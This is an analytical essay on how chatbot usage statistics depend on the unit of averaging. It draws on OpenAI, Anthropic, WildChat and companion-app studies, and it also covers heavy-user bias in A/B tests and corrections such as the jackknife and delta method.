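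According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026), a Greek report on the same release, more than 80% of the teens with sessions over three hours had made at least one request related to learning. That is a weak test for heavy users, because anyone who sends enough messages will probably pass it. If a teen sends 150 messages and each has a one-in-90 chance of being about learning, there is an 81% chance that at least one of them is. The share of those teens' messages or minutes that went to learning would be more informative. The same problem affects the claim in OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that in a given week nearly nine in ten of ChatGPT's teenage users turn to it to learn, look something up, build a skill or get work done. That figure counts a teen who asks one factual question and spends the rest of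 the week on role-play.

OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of teen conversations with a break reminder, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. This is a share of conversations, not of teens, so a teen who gets a reminder every evening counts seven times as much as one who gets a single reminder in a week. Measuring the reminder's effect would also require a comparison with equally long conversations that had no reminder, since some users would have paused or stopped within five minutes anyway.

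Surveys give a different impression of heavy use because they measure how often people use a product rather than how long. Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots* describes a Pew Research Center survey in which 16% of American teens said they used chatbots "several times a day" or "almost constantly". That is at least eight times the share with three-hour sessions in OpenAI's figures. The two figures are compatible because someone who asks five quick questions between classes uses a chatbot several times a day but may spend only a few minutes on it.

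### Averages without a distribution

An average and one figure for the extreme end leave most of the distribution unknown, and some of OpenAI's other publications give even less. In its June 2026 account of how adoption had grown, OpenAI reported a 50% rise in messages over a user's first six months. It used a 0.1% sample of accounts created since October 2025 and compared each user's latest 28 days with the first 28 days after signing up. It gave no median and no breakdown by level of use. If the 50% is a mean, very different patterns could produce it. All users might send 50% more messages or, if everyone started at the same level, one user in twenty might send eleven times as many while the rest sent the same number as before.

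Comparisons between groups of users don't show how concentrated use is among individuals. In the homework conversations analysed for OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026), people aged 18 to 21 made up around 25% of users and sent 30% of messages, which is about 29% more messages per person than other users sent. This mild difference between age groups is compatible with almost any degree of concentration within each group, and a few hundred people could be sending most of the messages from 18- to 21-year-olds.

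### Conversations about fiction in WildChat

Researchers outside the companies can measure concentration directly from public logs such as WildChat, a collection of conversations that the Allen Institute for AI gathered by offering free access to ChatGPT's models on the website Hugging Face. Users agreed to let the institute publish what they wrote. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied the 573,453 English-language conversations in the first release, which covers April 2023 to May 2024. They used a language model to classify whether the user was asking for fiction, including role-play, fan fiction and erotica, based on the first three exchanges of each conversation. On 300 conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, 97% of those the model classified as fiction were fiction, and it identified 94% of the fiction conversations.

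Fiction accounted for 195,271 conversations, or 34% of the total. Two percent of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of those conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimate the number of users at 10,082, which appears to count only people who asked for fiction. If so, about 200 people averaged at least 770 fiction conversations each, and the rest averaged at most four. When they limited the sample to one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%.

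That drop is much larger than the one between per-conversation and per-user averages in the example of 1,000 users, where the companion-style users opened few conversations. WildChat's heaviest fiction users opened a new conversation for each attempt at a story. A per-conversation average of a log like this one therefore weights heavy users nearly in proportion to their volume.

The paper measures the repetition by comparing opening prompts. A program converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups prompts whose numbers are very close. A user's repetition rate is one minus the ratio of groups to fiction conversations, so ten conversations that fall into four groups give a rate of 60%. The average rate was 42% across the 4,413 estimated users with at least two fiction conversations, 69% for the top 2% (88 users), and 85% for the ten most prolific.

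Part of that increase may come from the formula. Every user has at least one group, so someone with two conversations can't score above 50%, while someone with a thousand can reach 99.9%. A new prompt is also more likely to resemble an earlier one when the user has already written hundreds. Comparing equal numbers of prompts from light and heavy users would show how much of the difference remains.

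Judging by their individual histories, though, the heaviest users almost certainly repeated themselves. The most prolific one began the same or nearly the same scene from video game fan fiction thousands of times over several months, often breaking off mid-sentence so that the chatbot would supply the rest. Even 2,000 such conversations would be 1% of all the fiction in the log. Gupta and colleagues call people like this "infinite story demanders", and those who work on one story for a while before moving to another "story cyclers". One story cycler had more than 900 conversations over eleven months, most of them within a few weeks, and returned several times to a time-travel plot, changing a scarf into a magical scarf or giving the heroine a new motive.

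A conversation count doesn't measure whether these users were satisfied. The researchers accept that some people repeat a prompt because the story isn't right yet, but argue that many enjoy reading endless versions of it. They cite Reddit users who describe AI fiction as addictive, and earlier work on audiobook listeners who replay the same series. This evidence doesn't show why a particular WildChat user started again, and a product team that counted conversations would record the same increase in engagement whether the user was enjoying new versions of a story or struggling to get one right.

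The estimate of 2% also depends on how well the researchers could identify people. WildChat required no login, so they started from 12,947 IP addresses. A person who wrote from home and from a library would appear as two users. To correct for this, the researchers merged addresses in the same state that had sent nearly identical prompts. This reduced the count to 10,082, but it could also merge strangers who had copied the same template from the internet, creating one apparent heavy user with a high repetition rate. A shared address also makes several people look like one heavy user, as a shared account would where login is required.

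IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Study Reveals 2% of Users Drove 80% of AI Stories* is unclear about the unit, saying that 2% of "creative accounts" generated over 80% of "the total interactions". The 80% is a share of conversations, and the share of messages could be higher or lower. If the heaviest users often took one reply and started a new conversation, they sent fewer messages per conversation than people who developed a story over many turns. WildChat also isn't a sample of ChatGPT's users in general, since power users are more dominant in it than in a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs.

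### Transcripts and sessions in companion apps

Companion apps are designed for long relationships, so their logs might be expected to show even longer tails. *When Chatbots Accommodate* gives an indication from transcripts that users of Replika and Character.AI, two such apps, donated to an earlier research project. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses 145 of them and counts their length in turns:

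| App | Users | Transcripts | Total turns | Mean turns | Median turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 45 | 47 | 26,492 | 563.7 | 30 |
| Character.AI | 47 | 98 | 6,304 | 64.3 | 32 |

The median transcript length is almost the same for both apps, but the mean is nearly 19 times the median for Replika and only twice the median for Character.AI. The median Replika transcript had 30 turns, so the 24 shortest had at most 720 turns in total, under 3% of all Replika turns. The shorter half of the Character.AI transcripts could account for up to a quarter of that app's turns. Replika provided about a third of the transcripts but 81% of the turns, so a per-turn average across both apps would mostly reflect a few very long Replika transcripts.

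These figures can't substitute for the apps' full logs. Donors chose what to share, and people with a thousand turns of private conversation may be more willing than others to share them, or less. The researchers also removed transcripts that were too short for meaningful interaction, which raises the median. They excluded role-play unconnected to the user's real identity as well, which may have been some of the longest material. A transcript can also span many sessions, so one with thousands of turns could come from a single week or from a year of short evening chats.

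*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites interviews with 14 Replika users, who talked to the app daily in sessions that lasted from minutes to hours. Fourteen interviews are too few to estimate how many users are at each end of that range. Some of the 14 kept the app open while they worked. A timer that ran whenever the app was open would record eight hours for a user who kept it open all workday but wrote only a dozen messages, so ranking users by minutes could give a quite different list of heavy users than ranking them by messages.

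### Emotional conversations among heavy voice users

Heavy users can differ greatly from one another in what they talk about. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of emotional use in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. The MIT Media Lab, which collaborated with OpenAI on the study, also ran a separate trial with recruited participants. The study focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk aloud to ChatGPT and hear it answer in real time. The researchers expected live speech to encourage more emotional use than typing.

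Sampling began in the last quarter of 2024, soon after Advanced Voice came out. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of Advanced Voice messages on any single day became a "power user" and stayed in the study until it ended. A random sample of Advanced Voice users served as the control group. The paper's power users are therefore heavy users of any kind, including those who came for company.

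The rule selects people on their busiest days. It would include someone who talked to ChatGPT for a whole day on a long drive and rarely afterwards, but exclude someone who used it heavily every day and always ranked 1,100th. Among the power users the researchers later followed, only about half used the product on at least 14 separate days. Because the number of places is fixed, the rule also doesn't show what fraction of all voice users the group represents, or what share of voice messages came from it.

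Phang and colleagues then had a language model classify the transcripts, without anyone reading them. Five broad classifiers looked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence. If one of these detected something, narrower classifiers checked for specific signs, such as a user who asked for emotional support or expressed affection, or an assistant that called the user by a pet name. For each classifier, the researchers calculated the share of each user's conversations that it flagged, so every user has one rate regardless of how many conversations they had.

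To see how the rates varied among power users, they kept only those who held more than 80% of their conversations in English, about 6,000 people, and ranked them separately on each classifier. Most of the classifiers triggered in less than 1% of conversations for the majority of users. These classifiers triggered regularly only for the tenth of users with the highest rates, a small number of whom exceeded 50%. So most of these heavy users showed few of these signs, and a product team could not assume that its heaviest voice users were there for companionship.

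The paper concludes that a small number of users are responsible for a disproportionate share of emotional use. The rates make that very likely, but they don't give the share, which also depends on how many conversations each person had. If every user had the same number of conversations, and the classifier flagged 30% of the last decile's conversations and 1% of everyone else's, the last decile would account for 77% of the flagged conversations. If its members had three times as many conversations as other users, their share would be 91%, and if they had a third as many, it would be 53%.

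Power users had higher average rates than control users on every classifier, and more than double on a few, including the one for pet names. The groups differed less in their answers to a November 2024 survey, which 1,743 power users and 2,333 control users completed. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend or to find it more comfortable than talking to people face to face, but only a minority in either group held those views. The survey may have missed many of the people who talked to ChatGPT most, because answering was optional and the survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice was at first available only on phones.

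The researchers also followed the power users for about three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that a classifier flagged. Most lines were flat or sloped downward, but rates rose for a small group of users. Selection may explain some of the decline. People entered the study on an unusually busy day, so their later days would tend to be more ordinary even if their habits hadn't changed. If emotional conversations are more common on busy days, the measured rate would fall as a result. The data also can't show why some users' rates rose, since a change in the model would look the same as an event in the user's life, such as a divorce.

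All of these rates are for voice users in late 2024, before several newer generations of models, and they would probably have been too high for typed conversations even then. In a preliminary check of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones.

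## How common companion-style use looks per message, per conversation and per user

Published estimates of emotional or companion-style use range from 0.03% to 2.9% for ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These estimates are not directly comparable because some are shares of messages, some of conversations and some of users, and their definitions of such use also differ.

### One message from each conversation

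Chatterji and colleagues report that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role-play. They call these shares of messages, but their sampling makes the figures closer to per-conversation averages. They drew about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, giving each the same chance of selection, and then picked one message from each. A 200-message companion conversation therefore counts the same as a conversation with a single question.

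The researchers sampled from a table that was itself a sample, taken at a rate that varied over time, so they weighted the messages to match ChatGPT's total volume on each day. Within a day, every conversation still counts once, so long conversations have less influence than they would in a true share of messages. Weighting each message by the length of its conversation would correct this.

How much this matters depends on how long the conversations about relationships are, which the paper doesn't report. If 1.9% of conversations were entirely about relationships and ran five times as long as the others, they would contain 8.8% of all messages, compared with 1.0% if they ran half as long as the others.

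The labels don't match companion-style use very well either. A language model assigned each sampled message one of 24 labels, with up to ten earlier messages as context. Its examples for relationships and personal reflection include a user who feels worried, but also one who wants ideas for a tenth wedding anniversary. The examples for games and role-play include both a request for an AI girlfriend and a word game. A message that tells ChatGPT about an awesome day and asks how its day was is labeled greetings and chitchat, and a request for a story is labeled writing. The sum of 1.9% and 0.4% therefore includes some messages from people who didn't come for company and leaves out some from people who did.

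The researchers checked the labels against human judgments of 149 messages from WildChat. On broad topics, the model agreed moderately with the annotators' most common choice, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed with one another slightly less, at 0.47. The model chose Self-Expression, the broad topic that contains relationships, role-play and chitchat, less often than the annotators did, so the published shares may be somewhat low. The sample is too small to test the narrow labels well, because 149 messages with ChatGPT's mix of topics would include only three or four about relationships or role-play.

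Chatterji and his co-authors drew two samples from a smaller group of users, one proportional to message volume and the other capped at six messages per user. Comparing the share of relationship messages in the two would give a good idea of the gap between a per-message and an equal-user average, but the paper doesn't publish results under both samples for relationships or any other topic. In WildChat, limiting the log to one conversation per user cut fiction's share from 34% to 7.1%.

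The study's comparisons by education come closest to per-user averages. They cover about 40,000 users with a publicly listed occupation, and each person's shares are based on up to six conversations. Work accounted for 37% of messages among people without a bachelor's degree and 48% among those with some graduate education, compared with 27% of all consumer messages in June 2025. Averaging by user instead of by message may contribute to that difference, but people with public job records may also use ChatGPT more for work. The user sample also goes back to May 2024, when work made up a larger share of everyone's messages.

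Six messages per person are enough to estimate an average rate across many users, but not to count the users who ever discuss their relationships. If one in ten of a user's messages is about a relationship, there is a 53% chance that none of the six will be.

Chatterji and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article by Marc Zao-Sanders, which ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. Zao-Sanders based his ranking on Reddit and Quora posts and online articles, so it reflects what people write about publicly. People are probably more likely to post about falling in love with a chatbot than about asking one to shorten an email.

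### The figures for 2026

*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) extends the series to September 2026. The files cover a million classified messages a month from adults on individual plans. In September, practical guidance made up 28.1% of messages, writing 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and technical help 4.6%, according to *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* puts seeking information at 20.2%. That leaves 16.9% for the other two topics, Self-Expression and Other/Unknown.

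The release doesn't directly update the 1.9% or the 0.4%, because its files group the narrow labels into seven broad topics. One of these, Self-Expression, combines relationships and role-play with greetings and small talk, so a rise in it could come from more people confiding in ChatGPT or from more people greeting it.

Signals uses the same classification prompts as the 2025 paper, but the two series give different figures for the same months. In June 2025, the share for seeking information was 24% in the paper and 18.3% in Signals, according to Search Engine Journal. In July 2024, it was 14% in the paper and 16.7% in Signals. If Signals draws messages directly, as its description suggests, short conversations count for less than they did in the paper. This could explain the June 2025 gap, since a quick factual question probably makes a short conversation. It could also explain the July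 2024 gap only if people's factual conversations had gone from relatively long to relatively short within a year.

The paper also averages over 28 days and excludes users who gave their age as under 18, while Signals reports calendar months and requires a declared age of at least 18. A trend that joins the two series could therefore show a change caused only by the difference in method.

### Emotional conversations with Claude

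Anthropic reported in *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were affective, meaning personal exchanges that people enter for emotional or psychological reasons. The category covers relationship advice, coaching, counseling, companionship, and romantic or sexual role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

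Anthropic's researchers randomly sampled about 4.5 million conversations from 13 days in April 2025. They first removed requests for content such as cover letters and non-interactive stories. A model then labelled each remaining conversation as a whole and could assign it several categories. On 100 conversations that people also labelled, the model agreed with them about the type 84% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Appendix* (2025) to the post. If the model mislabelled even a few in every hundred ordinary conversations as affective, those errors would make up much of the 2.9%.

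The post describes the 2.9% as in line with earlier OpenAI research. This agreement is weak confirmation, because similar percentages can describe quite different amounts of use when the units and definitions differ.

Anthropic also argues that a small number of power users did not drive the results, since no affective category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample, though it adds that this doesn't rule out power users. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a sparse sample rarely catches the same person twice. Suppose Anthropic sampled 1% of all conversations, and that in those 13 days 100,000 people had one affective conversation each and 10,000 had 20 each. The sample would contain about 1,000 conversations from the first group and 2,000 from the second, spread over roughly 2,800 people. It would average 1.06 conversations per person, even though 9% of the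 full 110,000 people had two-thirds of the conversations.

Nor does the 2.9% show how many people use Claude this way. ForkLog reported the finding under the heading "The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support", but a small share of conversations can involve a large share of users. If every user had 20 conversations, three patterns would all produce 2.9%:

- 2.9% of users have only affective conversations.
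- Affective conversations are scattered at random, and about 45% of users have at least one.
- Nobody has more than one, and 58% of users have one.

Converting a share of conversations into a share of messages requires knowing how long the conversations are. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes Anthropic's observation that long conversations about counseling or coaching occasionally turn into companionship. If companionship tends to appear in long threads, its share of messages will be higher than its share of conversations. A user who writes to Claude every night in a single thread adds only one conversation to the count.

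Definitions can matter as much as units. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that in a later analysis of a million Claude conversations, about 6% sought personal advice, including on decisions about jobs, health and money. Relationships accounted for 12% of those advice conversations, or about 0.7% of the total. For ChatGPT, a Russian news report, The Geek's *Люди всё чаще доверяют ChatGPT личную жизнь. В OpenAI заметили тревожную тенденцию*, cites internal OpenAI documents obtained by *The New York Times*, in which about 15% of conversations were about life advice and nearly half of those concerned relationships and dealing with other people. That is around 7% of all conversations, well above the 1.9% in Chatterji and colleagues' sample, which also counts each conversation about once. A broader definition could explain the whole difference,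 though changes in use since 2025 may also have contributed.

### Users and messages in the same week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users may have been unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally, and that about 0.03% of messages suggested such an attachment. OpenAI looked for signs of exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone who enjoys a nightly chat and has a full social life would not meet that definition, so 0.15% is not an estimate of how many people use ChatGPT for company.

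If all the flagged messages come from the flagged users, the two figures are related by

share of messages flagged = share of users flagged × v × f

where v is the flagged users' average message volume as a multiple of everyone's average, and f is the share of their own messages that are flagged. With OpenAI's figures, v times f must equal 0.2. Using the average of about 26 messages per user per week from July 2025, that allows very different kinds of user:

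| Flagged users' volume (v) | Messages each per week | Flagged messages each per week | Share of their messages flagged (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth of the average | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Average | 26 | 5 | 20% |
| 5 times the average | 129 | 5 | 4% |
| 20 times the average | 514 | 5 | 1% |

People in the first row write to ChatGPT only about their attachment to it, while those in the last row use it all day and express attachment in about one of every hundred messages. Both cases are consistent with OpenAI's two percentages. You can't derive the 0.03% of messages from the 0.15% of users without knowing how much those users write and how much of it is flagged. Even with both percentages, you need v to find f.

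The third column is the same in every row because it is the number of flagged messages divided by the number of flagged users, and neither number depends on what else those users write. The average is five, but a small share of users could still account for most of the flagged messages. If 95% of the flagged users had one flagged message each, the other 5% would average about 81.

Because the percentages are rounded, the true values could be anywhere from 0.145% to 0.155% of users and from 0.025% to 0.035% of messages, so the 20% in the second row could be as low as 16% or as high as 24%. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For those estimates, the corresponding figure could be anywhere from 7% to 23% from rounding alone.

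The formula doesn't apply to suicide and self-harm. The company reports that 0.15% of users have conversations that include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, but its share of messages (0.05%) also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some of those messages probably come from people outside the 0.15%.

The share of users who show signs of attachment also depends on the length of the period measured. If the same people showed signs every week, the four-week share would be about 0.15%, the same as the weekly share. If different people did each week, and the user base stayed the same, the four-week share would be 0.6%. The share of messages would be 0.03% in both cases.

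### When one message is enough

A conversation contains many messages, so anyone who classifies messages but reports conversations needs a rule for combining them. In their controlled trial, which collected 31,857 conversations from 981 participants, Phang and colleagues applied their narrower classifiers to each message or exchange. If a classifier was triggered by any one of them, the whole conversation counted as flagged. (For the logs of heavy voice users, they gave the model the whole conversation at once.)

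This rule makes long conversations more likely to be flagged. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, independently of one another. It will flag about 5% of conversations with five messages, 39% of those with 50, and 87% of those with 200. Genuine signs of emotion also accumulate, since a long conversation gives a user more chances to say something affectionate.

The paper's appendix describes an adjustment. Let N be the number of messages or exchanges checked in a conversation, m the number flagged, and K the length of a standard conversation. If N is at least K, the conversation's score is

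1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The score is the probability that K messages picked at random from the conversation would include at least one flagged message. Conversations shorter than K keep the original rule and score either 0 or 1.

If K is 10, for example, a ten-message conversation with one flagged message scores 1, while a 100-message conversation with one flagged message scores 0.1. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, ordinary conversations of ten or more messages will score 0.096 on average, whatever their length, and shorter ones will still score less. The adjustment also lowers the score when the flag is correct, so a 100-message conversation in which the user says once that the chatbot is their only friend scores 0.1. A researcher who wants to know whether that ever happened would do better with the original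 rule and a more accurate classifier.

Phang and his co-authors compared participants by total time spent and found broadly the same pattern in the adjusted and unadjusted scores. The heaviest users scored relatively lower after the adjustment because they tended to have longer conversations, so part of the apparent difference between heavy and light users in the trial came from the scoring rule. The paper uses unadjusted scores in its main results because they are easier to interpret.

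Counting users can create the same bias. OpenAI doesn't specify how many flagged messages put someone in its 0.15%. If one is enough, and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000, a user who sends 26 messages in a week has a 0.26% chance of being counted by mistake. For a user who sends 2,000, the chance is 18%. The real error rate is presumably lower, since 0.26% is more than OpenAI's total, but heavy users would still be far more likely to be wrongly counted. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases.

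The unit of averaging may even affect whether voice or text use looks more emotional. In ChatGPT's logs, most classifiers flagged a larger share of voice conversations than of text ones. In the trial, text users showed more emotional cues than voice users when the researchers averaged across messages, according to the MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*. But the two results come from different people, and ChatGPT's users choose whether to type or talk, while the researchers assigned the trial's participants to one or the other. The reversal therefore can't be attributed to the change of unit alone.

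## What heavy users do to product experiments

Before a company gives everyone a new version of its assistant, it usually runs an A/B test. A few heavy users can distort the result. They can dominate the average, they are more likely than other people to enter a short test, and they can make the result look more certain than it is.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes such tests for a coding assistant inside the editor VS Code, and Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe the general procedure at Microsoft. A typical test goes like this:

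1. The company picks a small fraction of its eligible users at random.
2. It assigns them at random to the current version or the new one. Microsoft's system works out the assignment from each user's ID, so people keep the same version every time they come back.
3. It records what both groups do for a fixed period. Most Copilot tests run for at least seven days, some for 14, and the shortest for five.
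4. It computes each metric for both groups, along with a margin of error for the difference.
5. It checks that each group received its intended share of users, because a mismatch suggests a fault in the assignment or the logging.

Holidays, news and rival products affect both groups alike, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the new version.

Companies normally assign each user to one version of the assistant, because someone whose assistant changed from one message to the next would experience both versions. But many metrics average over messages. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) calls what a company assigns the randomization unit and what it averages over the analysis unit. The analysis is simple when the two units are the same, but in tests of AI assistants they often differ.

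### Fast phones at Snapchat

Chow warned in 2019 that averaging over events can bias a company's decisions toward the experience of heavy users. His evidence was the set of 152 Snapchat tests in which about a tenth of the results depended on the unit of averaging. *How to Measure Your App* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2020), which Chow co-wrote, gives the full counts.

The metrics measured delays, such as the time the app takes to open. The usual practice was to pool every recorded delay in a group and take the median or the 90th percentile, so people who opened the app more often counted more. For the user-level version, Snap computed the median or percentile for each person and then averaged those figures. Across the 152 tests, the researchers compared 8,338 results:

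| Event-level result | User-level: significant increase | User-level: significant decrease | User-level: not significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant increase | 39 | 1 | 178 |
| Significant decrease | 12 | 41 | 214 |
| Not significant | 213 | 221 | 7,419 |

The two methods disagreed on 839 comparisons, the 10.06% that Chow reported. That percentage makes the disagreement look small because neither method found a significant effect in most comparisons. The methods agreed on only 80 of the 919 comparisons in which at least one found a significant effect.

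But chance probably explains many of the disagreements. At the usual 5% threshold, about 417 of the 8,338 comparisons would look significant even if no change had affected performance. The two methods didn't find many more than that: 485 at the event level and 527 at the user level. So the table can't show how often heavy users really changed the answer.

One of the tests gives better evidence because the researchers could see why the methods disagreed. The event-level metric showed a significant effect (p = 0.007), while the user-level metric did not (p = 0.432). Only people with higher-end phones benefited from the change. They used the app more and so recorded more events, but most users had cheaper phones. Snap's analysts had also seen puzzling tests in which the app seemed to get faster while engagement fell or stayed flat. They found this contradiction only with event-level metrics.

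User-level metrics also have problems. A high percentile is hard to estimate for a user with few events, and Xie and colleagues found in simulations that the estimate tends to be too low. For example, if a user's waits for a reply are spread evenly between 0 and 10 seconds, the 90th percentile is 9 seconds. But if the user sends only two messages, even the longer wait averages only 6.7 seconds. Light users would appear to get faster service than they do, and a version that led them to send more messages would appear to slow the assistant down.

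The other problem is missing data. A person who never opens the camera has no camera delay, and the company can't enter a zero, as it could for a count of photos. Xie and colleagues recommend computing each metric at the event level, to see whether most events go well, and at the user level, to see whether most people have a good experience.

### Who gets into a short test

A test collects data only from people who use the assistant while the test is running. If someone uses the assistant on any given day with probability p, independently of other days, the chance that they appear at least once in k days is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A person who is active on 90% of days is almost certain to appear within a week. Someone active on 5% of days has a 30% chance of appearing within a week and a 76% chance within four weeks. Copilot's shortest test lasted five days, which would give that person a 23% chance.

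An equal-user average weights everyone in the test equally, so it still gives frequent users more weight than their share of the whole population. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 users are active on 90% of days and the other 900 on 5%. A new version raises the frequent users' reply rate by 10 points and lowers everyone else's by 3, the same effects as in the earlier 1,000-user example.

| Length of test | Frequent users who appear | Occasional users who appear | Equal-user average change |
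|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 90 | 45 | +5.7 points |
| 7 days | 100 | 272 | +0.5 |
| 14 days | 100 | 461 | −0.7 |
| 28 days | 100 | 686 | −1.3 |
| All 1,000 users | 100 | 900 | −1.7 |

After a week the company would see a small improvement, although the change made the assistant worse for 90% of its users by this measure. A per-message average doesn't depend on test length in this way. If everyone sends the same number of messages on the days they are active, frequent users send two-thirds of the messages whether the test lasts a day or a month, so the per-message change stays at +5.7 points. A one-day test gives the same figure under either average.

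*On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* calculates this bias for a different metric, the average daily total per user, such as messages per user per day. Users who don't appear during the test add nothing to the total, but leaving them out makes the denominator too small. The measured effect is therefore, on average, the true effect divided by the share of users who appear. In the example, 37% of users appear within a week, so a seven-day test would make the effect on messages per user look 2.7 times as large as it is.

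For a total, then, the bias exaggerates the effect without changing its sign. If the company reports a percentage change and the same share of users appears in each group, the bias cancels out, because it inflates both groups' totals by the same factor. For an average of users' rates, as the table shows, the bias need not cancel out in a percentage change, and it can turn a loss into a gain.

The paper shows that the bias in a test of k days is roughly the true effect times f(0)/k, where f(0) is the density of users whose chance of appearing on a given day is close to zero. Doubling the length of the test therefore only halves the bias. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, say that many websites have a significant proportion of such extremely light users.

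Their correction uses the jackknife, a method that recomputes an estimate with part of the data left out. For a seven-day test it works as follows:

1. Compute the effect from all seven days.
2. Leave out one day and recompute it, dropping anyone who was active only on that day. Repeat this for each of the seven days and average the results, which shows what a six-day test would have found.
3. Multiply the seven-day result by 7 and subtract 6 times the six-day result.

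If the bias is proportional to 1/k, the last step removes it. In the example, a seven-day test gives +0.499 points on average and a six-day test +0.841, so the corrected estimate is about −1.55, close to the true −1.7. With a 14-day test, the correction overshoots to about −2.0 because the bias in this example doesn't shrink exactly in proportion to 1/k. According to the paper, which develops the method for totals, the same techniques extend to averages of each user's rate.

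The researchers tested the correction on simulated 14-day experiments with 1,000 users in each group and a true effect of 0.333. The ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 on average, and the corrected one was too low by 0.002, which is within the simulation's margin of error. In a second simulation, where the effect faded as people used the product more, the correction reduced the error from 0.037 to 0.013. For real data, they give no figures and report only that the correction brought results from short tests closer to long-term results.

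The method assumes that users don't influence one another, that each user's chance of being active is the same every day, and that the new version doesn't change how often people come back. In the researchers' experience, most experiments meet the last condition, but the paper advises checking it by comparing active days in the two groups. Tests of companion-style products may often fail that check, because the products' makers are trying to bring people back more often. Nie and colleagues report that one version of Meta's character models raised engagement breadth, the average share of days on which users were active, by 8.8%.

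### Effects that seem to grow with use

Analysts often want to know whether an effect will last. On Microsoft's MSN homepage, a test replaced a button that opened Outlook.com with one that opened the Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people kept clicking because they expected it to open Outlook.com. The difference between the two groups shrank quickly from day to day, and Microsoft stopped the test early.

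One way to look for such patterns is to plot the effect by days of exposure, meaning each user's first day with the new version, their second, and so on. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that users with five days of exposure are probably the most engaged, so a trend may only reflect who is left. In the example with 100 frequent and 900 occasional users, a one-week test would show a change of +0.5 points on the first day of exposure. Only about 40 occasional users would reach a second day, and the average change among all users who did would be +6.3. By the fifth day, almost everyone left would be a frequent user, and the change would be +10. The company might conclude that people were learning to like the new version, although nobody's response to it had changed.

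### Margins of error that are too narrow

When a company assigns users to groups but averages over messages, it has less evidence than the same number of independent messages would provide. The usual formula for the margin of error leaves out the correlation between one person's messages. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.2 points for the per-message average, but the standard error is 3.3 points if the correlation is 0.2.

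The delta method, a general way of approximating the variance of a quantity computed from averages, corrects this. A per-message reply rate is the average number of answered replies per user divided by the average number of messages per user, and both averages vary with which users happen to be in the group.

Let sᵢ be the number of replies that user i answers, nᵢ the number of messages they send, and R the overall rate. For each user, compute

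dᵢ = sᵢ − R × nᵢ

This is how many more replies the person answered than they would have at the overall rate. The standard error of R is then approximately

SD(d) / (n̄ × √N)

where SD(d) is the standard deviation of the dᵢ, n̄ is the mean number of messages per user and N is the number of users. Deng and colleagues write the same formula in terms of the variances and covariance of s and n.

A group of five users shows how it works, although a real test needs far more people for the approximation to be reliable:

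| User | Messages | Answered replies | Expected at the overall rate of 64% | Difference (dᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6.4 | −2.4 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 6.4 | −1.4 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 6.4 | −3.4 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 6.4 | −2.4 |
| E | 60 | 48 | 38.4 | +9.6 |

The standard deviation of the differences is 5.4. Dividing it by 20 messages per user and by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 12 percentage points. The usual formula, which treats the 100 messages as independent, gives 4.8 points. User E accounts for 79% of the sum of squared differences, so most of the uncertainty comes from whether someone like E ends up in the group.

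Deng and colleagues tested the delta method on simulated data with 1,000 clusters, which can stand for users. A third of the clusters had about two observations each, half had about five, and a sixth had about 30. The larger clusters also had higher rates. The average over all observations typically varied by 0.0090 from one simulated data set to the next. The delta method estimated this variation at 0.0091, while the usual formula gave 0.0052. A company that relied on the usual formula would find a "significant" difference between two identical versions about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

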